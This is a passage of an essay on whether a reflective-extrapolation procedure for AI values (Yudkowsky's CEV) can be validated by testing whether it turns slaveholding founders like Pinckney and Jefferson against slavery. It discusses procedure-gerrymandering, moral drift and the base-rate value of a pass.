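It is reasonable to test a method on a question with a known answer, as people do when they put a thermometer in boiling water. But a thermometer stuck at 100 degrees would pass that test, and so would one whose owner had relabeled the scale until it read 100 there. A reflection procedure can pass the slavery test for much the same reasons.

### Adjusting the procedure until it passes

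A designer can keep changing the procedure. If Pinckney still wants slaves after fifty years of reading, the designer can add Quakers for him to talk to, then the people he owned, then another century. Each change may be defensible, but if the designer stops only when Pinckney condemns slavery, we learn nothing from his condemning it about whether the procedure can be trusted.

Yudkowsky calls it gerrymandering when programmers search through acceptable procedures for one that suits them especially well. He would allow them about three tries, which he counts as 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of 3). He thinks they should be extremely reluctant to try sixteen, which would be 4 bits.

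Suppose, for illustration, that a worthless procedure has a one in five chance of turning Pinckney against slavery by luck. With three such procedures, tried independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. With sixteen, it is 1 − 0.8¹⁶, or 97%.

Yudkowsky allows a small search if the first procedure finds no coherent wishes. The programmers could vary how far they extrapolate and try two orders of evaluation, but they could check only whether people's wishes agree, not what people agree on. Under that rule, a designer could not discard a procedure because it left people agreeing to keep slaves. Yudkowsky also writes that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," so someone could still refuse to run the procedure.

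To explain the rule, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and sincerely fear making a mistake. They ask what advice would stop an atheistic American Jew from ruining the future of Islam if he were building one, and decide to follow that advice themselves. "Study the Qur'an" would not work, because the American would ignore it. They need advice general enough to correct errors that the person following it cannot see. Yudkowsky would tell these programmers not to check whether the result followed the way of Islam.

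The Virginians who petitioned against emancipation could have tested procedures in the same way, rejecting any that failed to protect property in slaves. I think nobody needs to pretend to doubt that we are right about slavery and they were wrong. But our confidence comes from our own moral judgment, and a procedure that we have adjusted to match that judgment gives it no further support.

### A telephone to Archimedes

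In *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007), Yudkowsky looks for a way around the problem of knowing the answer in advance. He imagines a telephone to Archimedes that transmits ways of thinking instead of words. If you recommend votes for women because your culture considers this wise, Archimedes hears a recommendation to install a virtuous tyrant, because his culture considers that wise. If you argue carefully for equality before the law, he hears an equally careful argument that rich male landowners deserve special privileges, because you were arguing toward a conclusion you already held.

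Telling Archimedes that slavery is wrong would fail in the same way. He would hear that slavery is right and proper, because people in his time thought so. Yet at some point somebody must have turned against slavery without having set out to. Yudkowsky writes, "If you know your desired moral destination, you are already there." The puzzle is to find a habit of mind that leads away from slavery when the person using it does not know where it leads.

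The habits of two slaveholders from the founding period suggest candidates. Benjamin Franklin gave up his low opinion of black children's abilities after visiting a school for them. He had a habit of going to see the people he held opinions about. Edward Coles, who asked his teacher how anyone could hold a slave given the rights of man, had a habit of asking whether respectable people lived by what they taught.

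These are good habits, but we chose them because we know what conclusions they led to. A fever and a vision led Robert Carter to free hundreds of people, but nobody would recommend a fever as a way to reach moral conclusions. Yudkowsky suggests transmitting real doubts about the accepted methods of one's own culture, because a pretended doubt would reach Archimedes as an argument for deferring to authority. But John C. Calhoun sincerely doubted one of his country's most honored beliefs, that all men are created equal, and concluded that slavery was good.

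A commenter objects that the device could never work, because there is no single way to match a modern line of thought with an ancient one. He accepts the simpler lesson that nobody gets past the standard thinking of his time by repeating it. The designer of an extrapolation procedure should therefore choose habits of reasoning he would be willing to use on questions he hasn't settled, and should do so before he finds out what they would lead Pinckney to conclude about slavery.

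### Have values improved or only drifted?

The slavery test also depends on the assumption that our view of slavery is better than Pinckney's, not merely later. The same worry appears in the LessWrong post, about CEV in general. Yudkowsky hoped that extrapolating Archimedes and a modern American would give similar results. The post raises the question of what evidence there is that values have progressed, apart from the approval of people who hold modern values.

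An invented skeptic called Subhan raises the same challenge in Yudkowsky's *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008). If we measure progress by how close earlier people came to our present values, even a random walk will look like progress. Suppose a society's values take 100 random steps of equal size. Their typical distance from where they end up falls from 10 steps at the start to about 7 halfway through and 1 just before the last step.

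Phil Goetz goes further in *Value evolution*, another LessWrong post. He argues that there can be no evidence that morality has improved, because a society that thought some other set of values better would already have adopted it. He also argues that people adopt a moral advance when it becomes profitable for those in power, not because of reflection. He says the North rejected slavery because its growing season was too short to keep slaves busy all year, and that farm machines would soon have made the South give it up too. He doesn't expect values to settle, and he thinks the warrior virtues of the *Iliad* were closer to reflective equilibrium than Christian ethics has ever been.

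Goetz's history is weak. His commenters point out that factories can use labor all year, that machines did not pick most cotton until the mid-twentieth century, and that most tropical colonies in the Americas abolished slavery before the United States did. Economic interest clearly mattered, since Massachusetts had far fewer slaves to give up than Virginia, but it can't explain why Carter gave away a fortune.

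More importantly, another commenter argues that CEV starts from people's current values rather than from a prediction of future ones. If so, even proof that history was a random walk would not show that Jefferson's own reflection would be one. But given such proof, the designer could no longer use history as evidence that reflection improves people.

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the essayist Gwern Branwen questions whether the change has gone in one direction. He disputes the popular idea that people have steadily extended moral concern from the family to the nation, to all humanity and then to animals. He thinks this history leaves out everyone and everything that people have stopped caring about. Ancient people honored gods, sacred places and dead ancestors, which modern people mostly ignore. He also doubts that modern prisons are kinder than the measured floggings they replaced, citing at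 least fifty thousand American men in solitary confinement and an official estimate of 216,000 victims of sexual abuse in detention in 2008.

If gods don't exist, they are a poor example of a change in whom people care about, because only people's beliefs about the facts have changed. Branwen concedes that such cases depend on facts, and quotes C. S. Lewis's remark that sparing witches is no moral advance for people who don't believe in witches. But this objection doesn't apply to prisoners, who certainly exist, and people once took their duties to the dead very seriously. Jefferson helped weaken those duties, writing to Madison in 1789 that the dead had neither powers nor rights over the earth.

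Abolishing slavery was still an improvement, but Branwen's list shows that slavery is a biased test, because we chose the case where we are surest that we do better than our ancestors. A procedure that moved every founder toward modern opinion would pass, and it would also give the founders any mistakes we are making about prisons.

In *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel outlines a way to tell progress from random drift. He imagines scoring many cultures over centuries on twenty-six values, from −1 to +1. If history tends toward the right values, cultures that start far from them should move closer, and those that reach them should mostly keep them. If values drift at random, no values should be especially hard to abandon, and some cultures should move toward a given value while others move away from it.

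He has not carried out the survey, but the history of slavery gives some idea of how it might turn out. France abolished slavery in its colonies in the 1790s, Napoleon restored it, and France abolished it again in 1848. Since then legal abolition has mostly lasted, although Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to labor. That looks more like a value people rarely abandon than like drift. But a commenter notes that a random walk with momentum, in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely, could look similar. And as Schwitzgebel acknowledges, history might move in a direction unrelated to morality, such as toward whatever suits capitalism.

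### Wrong by the standards of their own century

Subhan's challenge uses present-day standards to judge everyone. Yudkowsky's account of moral error in *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) lets us judge people by their own principles instead. He was answering the philosopher Richard Chappell, who thought that if Bob uses "wrong" to mean whatever Bob's norms prohibit, Bob could hardly be mistaken about what is wrong.

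Yudkowsky replies that a person's morality resembles a short computer program with a very long output more than it resembles a list of verdicts. A simple machine with six internal states and two symbols can write more than 10¹⁴³⁹ symbols before it stops, and nobody could work out what they are just by reading its description. Likewise, Bob can hold principles without knowing what they imply. Yudkowsky lists several ways Bob could be wrong about their implications, and slaveholders probably provide an example of each.

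| Source of error | Example |
|---|---|
| A false belief about the facts | Jefferson expected emancipation to end in a war of extermination |
| A confused idea used to draw moral lines | Virginia's convention reasoned that slaves had never entered "a state of society" |
| A valid argument he has not yet considered | Coles had not compared slavery with the rights of man before he heard the bishop's lectures |
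| An influence he himself rejects | Henry kept his slaves for a convenience he refused to defend |
| A mistaken theory of what makes things right | The Amelia petitioners took Leviticus as settling the matter |

On this account, we could conclude that Jefferson was wrong about slavery just by showing that something he did violated his own principles. We would not have to judge him by modern values.

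People at the time condemned slavery without relying on later standards. Henry and Cushing both condemned it by principles that they or their state already held. In 1777 Prince Hall and other black men in Massachusetts petitioned the legislature for freedom as a natural right. This partly answers Goetz, because a society can find that it has failed by its own standards without first adopting somebody else's.

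But some eighteenth-century standards supported slavery, while others condemned it. Even if Leviticus was a mistaken authority, the Amelia petitioners also claimed property rights, which were not obviously a mistaken authority. This kind of evidence is even weaker against Pinckney, because his case did not rest on equal rights.

Yudkowsky recommends that we never say of a fellow human that we have nothing to argue about. He says that even a psychopath shares our moral framework if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about other people. We could ask whether Pinckney would take a pill that made him care about the liberty of the people he owned. Coles would not have needed one, and Henry might have taken it gladly, but nothing in Pinckney's speeches suggests that he would. Yudkowsky's recommendation is good advice for dealing with Pinckney, but it is not evidence that he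 would take the pill.

### Does reflection bring people together?

If reflection led nearly everyone to the same values, a procedure that got slavery right would probably get other questions right too. In their 2025 essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly reject the hope for such agreement.

On one view, people's present agreement is a poor guide to whether they would agree after much more reflection, because they have reflected so little so far. Two people who start at the same spot and each walk ten meters will still be close together, but if they walk a hundred miles, a slight difference in direction will leave them far apart. Similarly, Jefferson and a modern egalitarian might agree on slavery after a little reflection and still diverge after much more.

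Moorhouse and MacAskill argue mainly from what they call free parameters, which are choices that facts and logic leave open. Two people who both want to maximize happiness would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best, and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Reflection has free parameters too, such as how much weight to give one's first intuitions and how far to move from them. If there are no objective moral facts, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason for different people to settle all of these choices the same way. If there are such facts, people might find them so alien that they would not want to act on them.

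Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider what advanced AI could add. Each person might run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points and by different methods, each lasting the equivalent of millions of years. They expect this to expose a great many factual mistakes and bad inferences, but not to remove disagreement. Simulating Jefferson this way could show how often he ended up freeing his slaves, but not which of the simulated Jeffersons to believe.

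They mention slavery only in passing and don't use it to test a procedure. Whether slavery is wrong is an easier question than what the best future would be, so agreement about it is a weak guide to the harder questions, on which they expect people to differ.

### What a pass is worth

How much a pass or a failure should change our minds about a procedure depends on the founder. Jefferson already judged slavery wrong, so nearly any procedure, including many bad ones, would leave him condemning it. Imagine 100 trustworthy procedures and 100 untrustworthy ones. Suppose 99 of the trustworthy ones and 90 of the others pass, meaning that they leave Jefferson condemning slavery. A pass then raises the probability that a procedure is trustworthy only from 50% to 52%. A failure lowers it to 9%, since only one of the 11 procedures that fail is trustworthy, and is therefore a strong reason to discard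 a procedure.

Pinckney seems to be a harder and better test, but his results are more difficult to interpret. A faithful extrapolation has to start from his own values and might leave him a slaveholder, so that result would not prove the procedure faulty. It would still be a good reason not to use the procedure to decide anyone else's liberty. If the extrapolated Pinckney rejected slavery, the reason might be something in him that his speeches conceal, or the procedure might have replaced his values with ours, like the thermometer stuck at 100. A commenter on the LessWrong post raises a similar question about CEV, asking "what did you need the inputs for?" if Archimedes, a brain-damaged murderer and a chimpanzee all produced much the same output.

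We could detect a stuck procedure by checking its steps as well as its verdict. If Pinckney turned against slavery, we could ask which of his beliefs changed, what changed them, and whether he would have thought beforehand that the reason was good. We could also test the procedure on questions where people of his time were right and we may be wrong, but we have no agreed list of those questions.

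Slavery may also differ from future questions in that the people it wronged could object. Jame Hubbard ran away, Prince Hall petitioned, and Banneker wrote to Jefferson. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that people slaughter some 200 million chickens a day, and chickens can't organize or strike. They add that people may one day design digital minds that serve willingly, enjoy it and never complain, and that this servitude might still be bad. A procedure that led Jefferson to condemn slavery by making him listen to Hubbard could still approve of servitude when the servants don't object.
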